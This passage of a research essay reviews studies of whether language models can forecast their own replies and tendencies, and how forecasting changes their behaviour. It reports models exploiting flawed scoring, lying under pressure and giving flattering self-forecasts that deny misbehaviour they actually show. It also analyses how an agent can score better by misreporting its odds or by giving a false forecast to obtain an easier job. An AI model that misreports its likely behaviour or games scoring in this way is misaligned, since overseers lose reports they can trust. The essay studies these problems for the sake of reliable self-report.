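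*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) looked for the same ability in models without special training. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of a reply, such as the second or third, without reasoning first. Accuracy ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess such as "The" would have been right, so the comparison between models is more informative. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But this comparison pools the word task with three others, two of which don't involve forecasting. In one of those two, a model guesses a secret word from clues it wrote earlier. The word task also used temperature 0, so the replies weren't randomly sampled.

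#### Being told to give a different answer

A model could also reveal a forecast by acting on it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Second Chance Game, in which a model first answers a set of difficult questions. Later it sees one of them again with its answer blanked out, along with a message saying, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and then say something else. It is in effect a defiant agent like Bob, except that it is defiant because it was instructed to be, not by temperament.

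Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt is different. To control for this, Ackerman ran a neutral version, in which the message said that the response had been lost in transmission, and measured how much more often the model changed its answer in the real game. The best result was about half of the possible increase. For example, a model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game would have achieved 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

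A model could change its answers more often without foreseeing them, by guessing at random, choosing implausible options or making its answers noisier. Ackerman tested for all three. Random guessing would leave a model no better than chance on questions it had originally got wrong, but the models that changed their answers more often did better than chance. Models choosing implausible options would rarely pick their original second choice, and noisier answers would have higher entropy. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an increase that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

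Even these models, despite their foresight, changed their answers far less than 75% of the time, the rate that random guessing among four options would produce. They were also more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it at first. By contrast, a model that could simulate itself should find its confident answers the easiest to predict and avoid. For these three models, the answer to avoid was the most probable option, so the game doesn't test whether they can predict a random draw.

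### A distribution over replies

Binder and colleagues came closest to testing forecasts of sampled outputs. They had models continue lists of animals, sampling 20 replies per prompt at temperature 1. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second character of its reply is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. When asked what that character would be, a calibrated model would answer "a" 70% of the time.

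Training on its own behaviour made Llama much better calibrated. The average deviation between its forecasts and its behaviour fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour. The training examples contained only the most likely property of each reply, not how likely it was, so the result is good evidence that the forecasts drew on the model's own probabilities. However, the improvement was smaller when Llama forecast other properties.

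Calibration here describes the whole set of forecasts, because each forecast was a sampled character. In the 70/30 case, a model that is perfectly calibrated in this sense would be right about an individual reply only 58% of the time. It would be right more often if it always forecast "a", but it would then look badly calibrated on this measure.

#### The problem of similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a general problem with comparing a model's forecasts of its own outputs with another model's forecasts of them. GPT-4o might predict Llama's outputs badly just because the two models are very different. A fairer comparison would use a model very similar to Llama. If that model predicted Llama's outputs as well as Llama did, Llama's knowledge of itself would not be privileged.

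The researchers tested 21 models with downloadable weights, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit them better than they fit the probabilities of a model that differs only in those starting numbers.

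The correlation between the two measures was no higher than 0.25 in any of the models (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). A model's answers also matched a twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models were, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. They found the same when the models chose between two possible next words, even in strings of random words, where there was no right answer to lead all the models to the same choice.

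This is weaker evidence about self-forecasting than it may seem, because the prompts asked which sentence or word was better, not which the model was more likely to write. A model could answer from text about English in its training data, without using its own probabilities. The models also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly before such training too. But the objection about similarity still applies to Binder and colleagues' comparison and to Naphade and colleagues', since neither tested models against nearly identical ones.

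#### Do models know their own temperature?

Even if a model could read the probabilities in its network, it would need to know its temperature to forecast its sampled replies. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from it whether its own temperature was high or low. They counted this as a modest form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare the model to a person who learns that they have a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else could also read. They propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

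In one study, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judged their own temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, which used only clearly high and clearly low temperatures, their judgements were no better than chance. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models given the same prompt and sentence.

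#### Forecasting the outcome of reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers is harder to forecast, because its conclusion can depend on reasoning it hasn't yet written. Naphade and colleagues tested this with 196 ethical dilemmas on which other models had disagreed. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step and then stated the probability that it would take each of two actions. The researchers averaged these probabilities over ten runs. In another condition, the model predicted, without reasoning, the probabilities it would give after reasoning. In a third, it gave its own probabilities immediately.

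GPT-5.2's predictions had a much lower KL divergence from the probabilities it stated after reasoning than its immediate answers did, so the model wasn't just repeating its immediate answers as predictions. But Naphade and colleagues never counted how often it chose each action. It could correctly predict that it would state a 60% probability for an action and then take that action every time, much as the models in *Failure to Mix* failed to follow the probabilities they had worked out.

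The prediction prompt may also have improved the model's judgement instead of revealing what it knew about itself. In Qwen3-32B, the prompt made one of the network's later layers spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. When Naphade and colleagues copied this attention pattern into the runs with immediate answers, it accounted for 24% of the difference between the two kinds of answer. They conjecture that the wider attention produces a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, some of the improvement came from that analysis rather than from foreseeing a later conclusion.

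None of these studies had a model state probabilities for its own sampled reply and then scored them against the replies it gave.

### A rate across situations

People who deploy a model usually want to know how it tends to behave, such as how often it gives in to a user who wrongly insists its answer is mistaken. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' forecasts of their own tendencies on nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to users, exploiting a flawed scoring system, lying under pressure, and several kinds of misbehaviour by agents with access to tools. Six of the twelve models were small or medium-sized. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

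Each evaluation covers several situations. In the test of giving in to users, each situation is an academic subject, and the rate to forecast is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would act in a certain way. They calculated the correlation between its forecasts and its measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly with the measured rates, even if the forecasts were all too low.

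The average correlation was 0.04, so the models' descriptions of themselves barely helped predict where they would behave worse. When the models saw the exact test questions and forecast their behaviour on each one, the correlation rose to 0.24. The table compares these results with two controls. In the first, the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". In the second, Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour from what the other models had said about themselves.

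| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to distinguish from chance, so asking a model about itself was not detectably better than asking it about AI agents in general. A model's forecasts also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The most accurate predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with it and required no forecasts from any model.

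Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the twelve models, reached 0.28 with the same records. The useful information was evidently in the records, and the models had no special advantage at predicting themselves from it.

Similarity between the models may explain this result for factual accuracy, where they behave roughly alike and so have little individual behaviour to know about. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between situations was specific to a model. Similarity doesn't explain the result on a test of whether customer-service agents break their company's rules, where the figure was about 97% and self-report still had a correlation of only 0.01. Forecasts based on the exact questions added a little information beyond the other models' average behaviour, though some of it may have come from a better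 reading of the questions.

The three larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison. The estimated improvement was 0.02, with a margin of error that included a gain of 0.17. Turning on reasoning improved some forecasts based on the exact questions, but it also improved the answers about AI agents in general.

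Unlike the single-reply tests, Blandfort and Pawar's study measured behaviour from repeated samples, though it collected the forecasts at temperature 0. They point out that this mismatch could make all the forecasts too high or too low but shouldn't much affect their correlation with behaviour.

#### Flattering answers

The models consistently forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, their forecasts for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower. Seeing the exact questions reduced the gap to 9 points. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

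A model's flattering forecast about itself can be more accurate than its forecast about AI agents in general. In the test with the flawed scoring system, a model can get a higher score by choosing an answer it believes is wrong. When the models worked from a description of the test, their forecasts for themselves were 2 points too low, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points above the models' own real rates. Across all nine evaluations, forecasts about AI agents in general tended much less to understate those rates, but their average error was slightly larger, at 27 points instead of 25.

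This may be partly because the models treated questions about themselves as questions about their principles. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general. The models tended to reply that they would not misbehave when asked about themselves, but to estimate a frequency when asked about other agents.

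Models predicted less exploitation when the question described it more explicitly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first forecast that it would exploit the scoring system 75% of the time. When Blandfort and Pawar explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its average forecast fell to zero. They conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model says it would not do something. They recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general when the behaviour can't be measured directly.

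### Why single replies may be easier to forecast

Binder and colleagues' positive results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's negative ones because the models were forecasting different things. To forecast the second character of a reply, a model has to process the quoted prompt, and in doing so it may already calculate much of what it would need to write the reply. Training then only has to teach it to report that information. A model can't calculate the rate at which it abandons correct answers about chemistry in this way, because that rate depends on how it would respond to many different questions. The rate may not appear anywhere in the network while the model is answering a question about itself.

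Blandfort and Pawar offer this as a hypothesis. It fits their finding that fine-tuning models on questions like those of Binder and colleagues improved forecasts of single replies but not of rates across situations, and it fits results on what models can report about their current internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of Anthropic's models. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before the concept had affected anything they wrote.

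If the hypothesis is right, a model could forecast a rate by simulating its reply to each test question and averaging the results. The models could have tried this in Blandfort and Pawar's version with the exact questions, where they forecast one question at a time. Yet their answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. Either the models didn't simulate their own replies without training, or the simulations were too poor to help. Blandfort and Pawar suggest having a model write out its reply to each question before forecasting, which would show whether it can use a simulation when prompted to produce one.

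## What forecasting itself does to a model's behaviour

If a model tends to defy or follow its own forecasts, making a forecast changes what it does, and might make its actions more random or less. Most studies of self-forecasting treat the model's behaviour as fixed and test only whether the model can predict it. A direct test would compare how much a model's actions vary when it has made a forecast it can see and when it has not. The closest experiments train models on their own records, or leave a model's self-report in the conversation where it then acts. Other evidence is indirect because it comes from models that weren't asked to forecast their actions.

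### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. For some questions, a model affirms a behaviour by answering "yes", and for others by answering "no". Its acquiescence gap is how much more often it affirms behaviours when that takes a "yes" than when it takes a "no", so rates of 80% and 50% give a gap of 0.3. They chose this gap because it varies from model to model, so a model can't forecast it well from general knowledge about AI. In training, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was its own measured rate of "yes" answers.

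The training also changed the gaps, so a trained model's forecasts could fit its old behaviour, its new behaviour or both. The table gives results for 40 categories that Blandfort and Pawar kept out of training. The last three columns are correlations, which measurement noise limits to about 0.98. Blandfort and Pawar's caption is loosely worded, so the headings here follow its most natural reading.

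| Model | Drift in the gap | Forecasts and behaviour before training | Trained forecasts and old behaviour | Trained forecasts and new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |

Blandfort and Pawar write that the forecasts of Llama, which drifted most, partly describe its old behaviour. On this reading of the columns, that is truer of Qwen, whose forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, while Llama's fit its new behaviour much better. The scores against old and new behaviour do differ more for models that drifted more, by under 0.01 for Gemma and DeepSeek, about 0.10 for Qwen and about 0.20 for Llama. This is unsurprising, since the two scores can't differ much if the behaviour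 has hardly changed.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. In a second round, they would measure the trained model and train the original model again on the new record. The process would reach a fixed point when training on a record produced a model whose behaviour matched that record. Repeated rounds could converge or oscillate, as they could when a forecaster keeps announcing the latest response. Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in one round. We can't tell from the figures for Llama whether a second round would move it less than the first, or back toward where it started.

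The drift also measures only how far the models' behaviour moved, not whether it became more random. On a separate test of demographic bias, training made three of the four models more like other models and easier to forecast, though not necessarily more regular. The correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour on that test rose by 0.41, but a predictor that used only other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12. Some of Gemma's apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore have come from its behaviour becoming more typical.

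Any fine-tuning can change a model, so without a comparison in which models train on another model's record, it is unclear how much of the drift came from learning to forecast. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, suggest that most of the drift is avoidable. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its response. In one version, they added a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities on ordinary chats. The KL divergence from the original model was then only 0.03, about the same as storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would produce. The penalty didn't make the predictions more accurate, but it kept the training answers from going out of date.

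Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used a similar penalty and found that it affected whether the model's explanations fitted its behaviour before or after training. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The correct answers always came from the original model. Even with the penalty, behaviour drifted somewhat, and where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The amount of drift can't fully explain this, though, since Llama drifted more than Qwen in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, yet its forecasts fitted its new behaviour better.

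Guo and colleagues also found a possible reason why training a model's self-descriptions changes its behaviour. They copied a model's internal activity on one prompt into its processing of another, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. If the same internal computations produce both the behaviour and the description, changing one will tend to change the other.

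### Self-reports that stay in the conversation

A self-report can also affect behaviour without training, because each token a model produces depends on the whole conversation so far. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they intended to approach a specific task, then had them do the task in the same conversation. The tasks tested risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. The prompts did not tell the models to act as they had said they would.

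On the first three tasks, the average correlation between models' self-reports and their behaviour was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. But on the bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' questionnaire answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was almost uncorrelated (−0.02). Having the questionnaire in the conversation must therefore have changed what the models did.

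This apparent compliance may be a response to the questions rather than to the models' own answers. Each questionnaire describes a way of behaving and asks the model to assess it, and Kocielnik and colleagues think this may work as a weak instruction. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing the model's recorded answers with the opposite ones before the task begins. If behaviour followed the altered answers, the self-report would be the cause.

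In the shared conversation, one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead tended to do the opposite of what it had said, with correlations of −0.73 for honesty and −0.40 for sycophancy. Defiance could explain these figures, but so could misleading self-reports. Neither this result nor those of the other models settle whether self-reports make behaviour more random. A compliant response pushes the self-consistent forecast toward certainty, but Kocielnik and colleagues measured how well reports predicted behaviour, not how much the behaviour varied from run to run.

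### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026) measured randomness in *From Simulation to Enaction*, but they didn't ask for forecasts. They calculated the entropy of a model's next-token distribution at each point in a text. For Llama 3.1 70B after post-training, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, which is equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

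Chat replies may just be easier to continue than web pages, so G. and Lindsey also had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect grew with model size, from about zero at around 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text across size classes, but that ratio can't describe the smallest models in this comparison.

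G. and Lindsey tested versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. The pretrained version was no more certain on its own text than on other models' text. After training to imitate example answers, the model was more certain on its own text, but only if the prompt marked that text as the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to unmarked text, and training with rewards for checkable answers strengthened it. Jang, Kim and Lee had found that each of these three stages also made OLMo 2 worse at sampling from a stated distribution.

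#### The role of surprise

Part of the explanation is how surprising each new token is. A token's surprise is the model's log loss on it, which on average equals the entropy if the model samples at temperature 1. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and found that tokens more surprising than average raised the entropy of the next prediction, while less surprising tokens lowered it. In chat format, entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

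Some patterns of internal activity tracked surprise. Pushing Llama's activity toward the pattern for high surprise raised its entropy, and pushing toward the pattern for low surprise lowered it. A similar intervention on the patterns that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect.

Sampling at a low temperature can create a feedback loop. The decoder usually picks likely tokens, which narrow the next distribution and make likely tokens even likelier. The pretrained version of Llama already behaved this way. Its entropy stayed roughly level when it generated text at temperature 1, fell steadily at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. The loop resembles a compliant agent, because each expected step makes the next one more certain.

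The post-trained model also settles on a topic early. When G. and Lindsey asked it 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it chose from far fewer foods than the pretrained model. In another test, they wrote the first few words of the answer, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when the prompt had left the choice of food open than when it had specified haggis. The pretrained model's entropy was lower when the choice had been left open.

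Llama could often report that someone else had written its opening words. It seems to have compared them with a plan it stored while reading the prompt, since replacing the stored information could reverse its answer. Such a plan is close to what Velleman calls an intention, a prediction that helps make itself come true. But the comparison didn't use the patterns for surprise, so a model's explicit reports about its own text have a different cause from its lower entropy on that text.

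#### Does acting favour determinism?

G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training turns a model from a simulator of many characters into an agent that acts as one of them. Such an agent can benefit from being more deterministic, because a random draw is then less likely to disrupt what it is doing. If this is right, a model that anticipates its own output has a reason to become more deterministic.

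G. and Lindsey also raise a simpler explanation that fits the results. Training on assistant answers might just make the model more confident about text in that style. Its own replies would then contain few surprising tokens, and its existing response to surprise would lower entropy further. This would account for the early stages of OLMo 3's training, in which the model learned from fixed answers and never from the results of its own current output. G. and Lindsey also cite evidence that a common reinforcement learning technique reduces entropy even when the rewards are random. Their experiments used fairly old models and simple questions, and they don't know what happens when an agent's own text alternates with web pages and tool results.

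### Making oneself easier to predict

According to a more general argument from 2026, language models have no goals beyond prediction, and they act to make their predictions come true. Once a model is connected to tools, its tokens affect the world, and those effects become part of its next input. On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I will pick up the glass" counts as an action if believing it leads the system to pick up the glass.

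An agent that minimised its own prediction error would become more regular. If it sometimes does A and sometimes B, it has some log loss even with perfect self-knowledge, but it can reduce the loss to zero by always doing A. Pretraining doesn't reward this, because the text the model has to predict is already written and the model can't change it. Post-training usually rewards good answers, and a predictable answer isn't necessarily a good one. Applying the argument to language models therefore requires evidence that trained models still act to reduce prediction error. Their lower entropy on their own text is consistent with that, but growing confidence in a familiar style would explain it equally well.

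In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) created the incentive deliberately. They trained small networks both to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews and to predict the activity of some of their own neurons. The network's total error was a weighted sum of its classification error and the average squared difference between its predicted and actual activity. Training could reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict.

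The networks became simpler on all three tasks. Their final weights were more tightly clustered, and the networks effectively used fewer parameters by one measure. The change was usually greater when self-prediction counted for more. Accuracy changed little, except that the smallest of the digit networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction counted for too much. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should also be easier for others to predict, but they didn't test this.

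A network could get the same result without learning anything about itself. If it always predicts zero activity, its self-prediction error is the average square of its activity, so training will shrink the activity toward zero. Engineers already simplify networks by directly penalizing large activity, so a fair comparison would be with networks trained that way. The networks in the experiment also classify the same input the same way every time, so simpler internal activity doesn't mean less random action.

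*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites this result but has networks predict how their function would change if someone altered part of their internal structure, instead of predicting their current activity. This is closer to knowing what one would do under different conditions, though it still isn't a forecast of a choice.

### The missing test of defiance

None of these studies rewarded a model for acting against a forecast that it had made and could see. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, models had to avoid an earlier answer, but they never stated or saw a probability. Guo and colleagues came close by training a model on explanations, some of which were designed to contradict its current behaviour. When at least 70% of the explanations were correct, the model learned to describe its current behaviour. At 60% or less, its explanations no longer matched either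 its old or its new behaviour. Its behaviour stayed about equally close to the original model's throughout. The model did not visibly defy the false explanations, but it had nothing to gain by doing so.

A proper test could ask a model to choose between two letters, A and B. The model first states the probability q that it will choose A. Researchers put this forecast into a new prompt, and the model then chooses, earning 3(1 − q) points for A or q points for B. The two letters earn the same when q = 3/4, so A earns more after any lower forecast and B earns more after any higher one. This is Bob's rule with the jump moved from 1/2 to 3/4. The points are uneven because a model might state a probability of 1/2 merely out of habit.

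Between rounds, researchers would measure how often the model chose A and train it, in small steps, to forecast that frequency. If the theory is right, the forecasts should settle near 3/4. That wouldn't be enough to show that the model randomises, because a model that always chose A after a forecast of 0.74 and always chose B after 0.76 would also keep the forecasts near 3/4 and choose A about three quarters of the time across rounds. Researchers would therefore have to sample many choices after the same forecast. A model that responded smoothly to forecasts would choose A in about 75% of those samples, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, while a model that switched abruptly from A to B at 3/4 would have almost no entropy on either side of that point.

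The experiment would need at least two comparison groups. One would earn points for acting as forecast, and its forecasts should move to 0 or 1. The other would make and learn from forecasts in the same way but never see them before choosing, which would show how much the training alone changes behaviour. It would also help to give half of the defiant models a random-number tool, because models rarely manage an uneven mix of choices unaided. Without the tool, a model that had learned it should choose A three quarters of the time might still fail to do so.

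## Honest self-report when the act is random or reacts to the report

If someone asks an agent "What will you do?", it can name one action, give a probability, answer conditionally ("A, unless you tell me you expect A") or decline to forecast. The table applies the first three kinds of answer to agents from earlier sections. In each case, the agent hears its own answer, and "I will do A" counts as a forecast that A has probability 1.

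| Agent | "I will do A" | A probability | A conditional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores forecasts, does A 70% of the time | Right 70% of the time | 0.7 is correct | Correct, but the condition makes no difference |
| Mildly defiant, f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q | Right 40% of the time | 0.6 is correct | "A 40% of the time if the forecast is A, 90% if it is B" is correct |
| Bob | Always wrong | None is correct, unless he tosses a coin at 1/2 | "A only if the forecast is below 1/2" is correct |
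| Compliant party guest (A is going) | Always right | 0 and 1 are both correct | "I'll go if you expect me and stay home if you don't" is correct |

A calibrated probability can still mislead. Suppose a customer-support model escalates every complaint in English and none in Spanish, and 70% of complaints are in English. A report that it escalates 70% of complaints would be accurate, but it would mislead a customer who writes in Spanish, whose complaint won't be escalated.

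An agent that declines to forecast its action can still mislead people about what it knows. For example, an agent that knows it does A 95% of the time would mislead people if it said it had no idea what it would do. But Bob tells the truth if he says that any action he named would be the wrong one.

### Is "I would do A" dishonest at 70%?

Suppose the support model escalates complaints at random with probability 0.7, has an accurate estimate of that probability, and tells a customer "I would escalate it." This isn't a lie in the usual sense, because by the model's own estimate the statement is probably true, and no other action is more likely. It does no harm if the customer takes it as a best guess, but to a customer who takes it as something to rely on, the model has expressed complete confidence when it has only 70%.

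The flat answer is worse coming from a model than from a person, because a person who says "I'd take the train" is usually talking about one journey, while a model may face the same situation thousands of times. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If a business hears "I would escalate" and hands over 1,000 complaints, it will expect 1,000 escalations and get about 700.

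Anthropic also asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, and not to create false impressions even with technically true statements. By that standard, the flat answer is misleading if the model knows the odds and expects the listener to rely on it. Saying "about seven times in ten" would fix the problem completely, though even "probably" would fix most of it.

If the model drew its answer at random with the same odds as its action, the answers would be calibrated as a set, but every customer would still hear a definite answer about an action that is uncertain.

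### When the report moves the outcome

A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it describes. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but this guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this assumption, such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

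Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the general problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome after making the report. An honest report is therefore a self-consistent forecast, and they ask whether a forecaster who wants the best score will give one.

Take the mildly defiant agent, with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q, and score its self-report with the Brier score, a common proper scoring rule. The penalty is the squared difference between the report and the result, which is 1 if the agent does A and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the penalty for a report of q is

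(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term measures how inaccurate the report is. The second measures how unpredictable the action is, and it is largest when f(q) = 1/2. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, this agent can change the second term through its choice of q.

If it reports 0.6, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24. For this agent, the total simplifies to 0.9 − 2.3q + 2q², which is lowest at q = 2.3/4 = 0.575. The agent therefore scores best by reporting 0.575, even though it knows it will then do A with probability 0.6125. The inaccuracy adds about 0.0014 to the penalty, but the more predictable action reduces it by about 0.0027, so the total falls from 0.24 to about 0.2388.

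Compliant agents can have a stronger incentive to misreport. For the mildly compliant agent with f(q) = 0.4 + 0.5q, the expected penalty simplifies to 0.4 − 0.3q. The self-consistent report of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.16, but the best report is 1, which leads the agent to do A 90% of the time and lowers the penalty to 0.10. The agent therefore scores best by saying that it is certain to do A, although it knows there is a 10% chance that it won't.

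Bob's best report under this rule is 1/2. The report is honest if he tosses a coin and false if he doesn't, but his penalty is 0.25 either way.

Such cases are common. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response functions have only one self-consistent report, and a different report scores better. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitable range of smooth functions, the best report is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also prove that under the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most the steepest slope of the response function multiplied by that report's distance from 1/2. For the defiant agent this limit is 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375, which is exactly the gap between its best report, 0.575, and the true probability, 0.6125.

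#### Two outcomes and more than two

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer wants, if the designer knows a limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the report. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with exponential scoring rules. An exponential rule just steep enough to keep errors within 0.01 would move the defiant agent's best report from 0.575 to about 0.593, and the agent would then do A with probability 0.603.

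But such rules reward accuracy very unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the true probability is near 2/3, but only a few cents when it is near 1/2. A model trained this way might learn to forecast well only where errors are heavily penalized. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this unevenness, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

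With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function up to a given steepness. When the report has little influence, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear response functions, the quadratic rule left an average distance of 0.10 between the best report and the true probabilities. An agent choosing among A, B and C may therefore have a reason to misreport its odds under any proper scoring rule.

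#### Removing the incentive to steer

One remedy is for the agent to choose its report as if the report had no influence, by repeatedly replacing it with the probability it produced. This is the trial-and-error search that leads to 0.6 for the mildly defiant agent, and it stops only at a self-consistent report. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained this way could be safer, because it reports honestly and doesn't choose its forecasts for their effects.

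Another remedy is to remove the unpredictability term from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) does this by using several outcomes observed after the same report. The scorer squares the gap between the report and the observed frequency p̂ of A, then subtracts p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of observations, to correct for chance. With at least two observations, the average result is exactly (q − f(q))², which is lowest at q = 0.6 for the defiant agent. This would be impractical for most elections and economies because they can't be rerun, but researchers can run a language model a hundred times after the same report.

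### Conditional answers

Even if Bob never tosses a coin, he can say something true about what he will do. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example from public health. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the probability of many Covid cases above 1/2, and distancing always keeps cases low. Every forecast of whether there will be many cases is then wrong. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct, and stays correct after the officials read it.

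This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only by affecting whether officials impose distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which things influence which, this kind of separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

Bob's conditional answer passes the test if he reacts only to the number on the screen. It fails if he also resents hearing his own rule and breaks it out of spite. The answer "A, unless you tell me you expect A" is weaker still, because it is wrong if the listener says nothing and Bob works out the expectation himself, as Scriven's chooser does.

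A conditional answer also gives the agent new ways to mislead, because the listener usually sees what happens under only one of the conditions. Suppose a model would succeed at one job half the time and at another a quarter of the time, and the user will assign it whichever job it rates higher. If the model is honest, it gets the first job and an average Brier penalty of 0.25. If it falsely gives itself a 20% chance on the first job, it gets the second, which it correctly rates at 25%, and its penalty falls to about 0.19. The user can check only the second forecast, which is accurate. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from earlier work on decision-making, show that the forecaster will choose well for the user if its reward is the benefit the user gets. Adding a small bonus for accuracy also makes it forecast honestly for the job it does, provided one job is better than the other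 by at least a known amount.

### When several reports would come true

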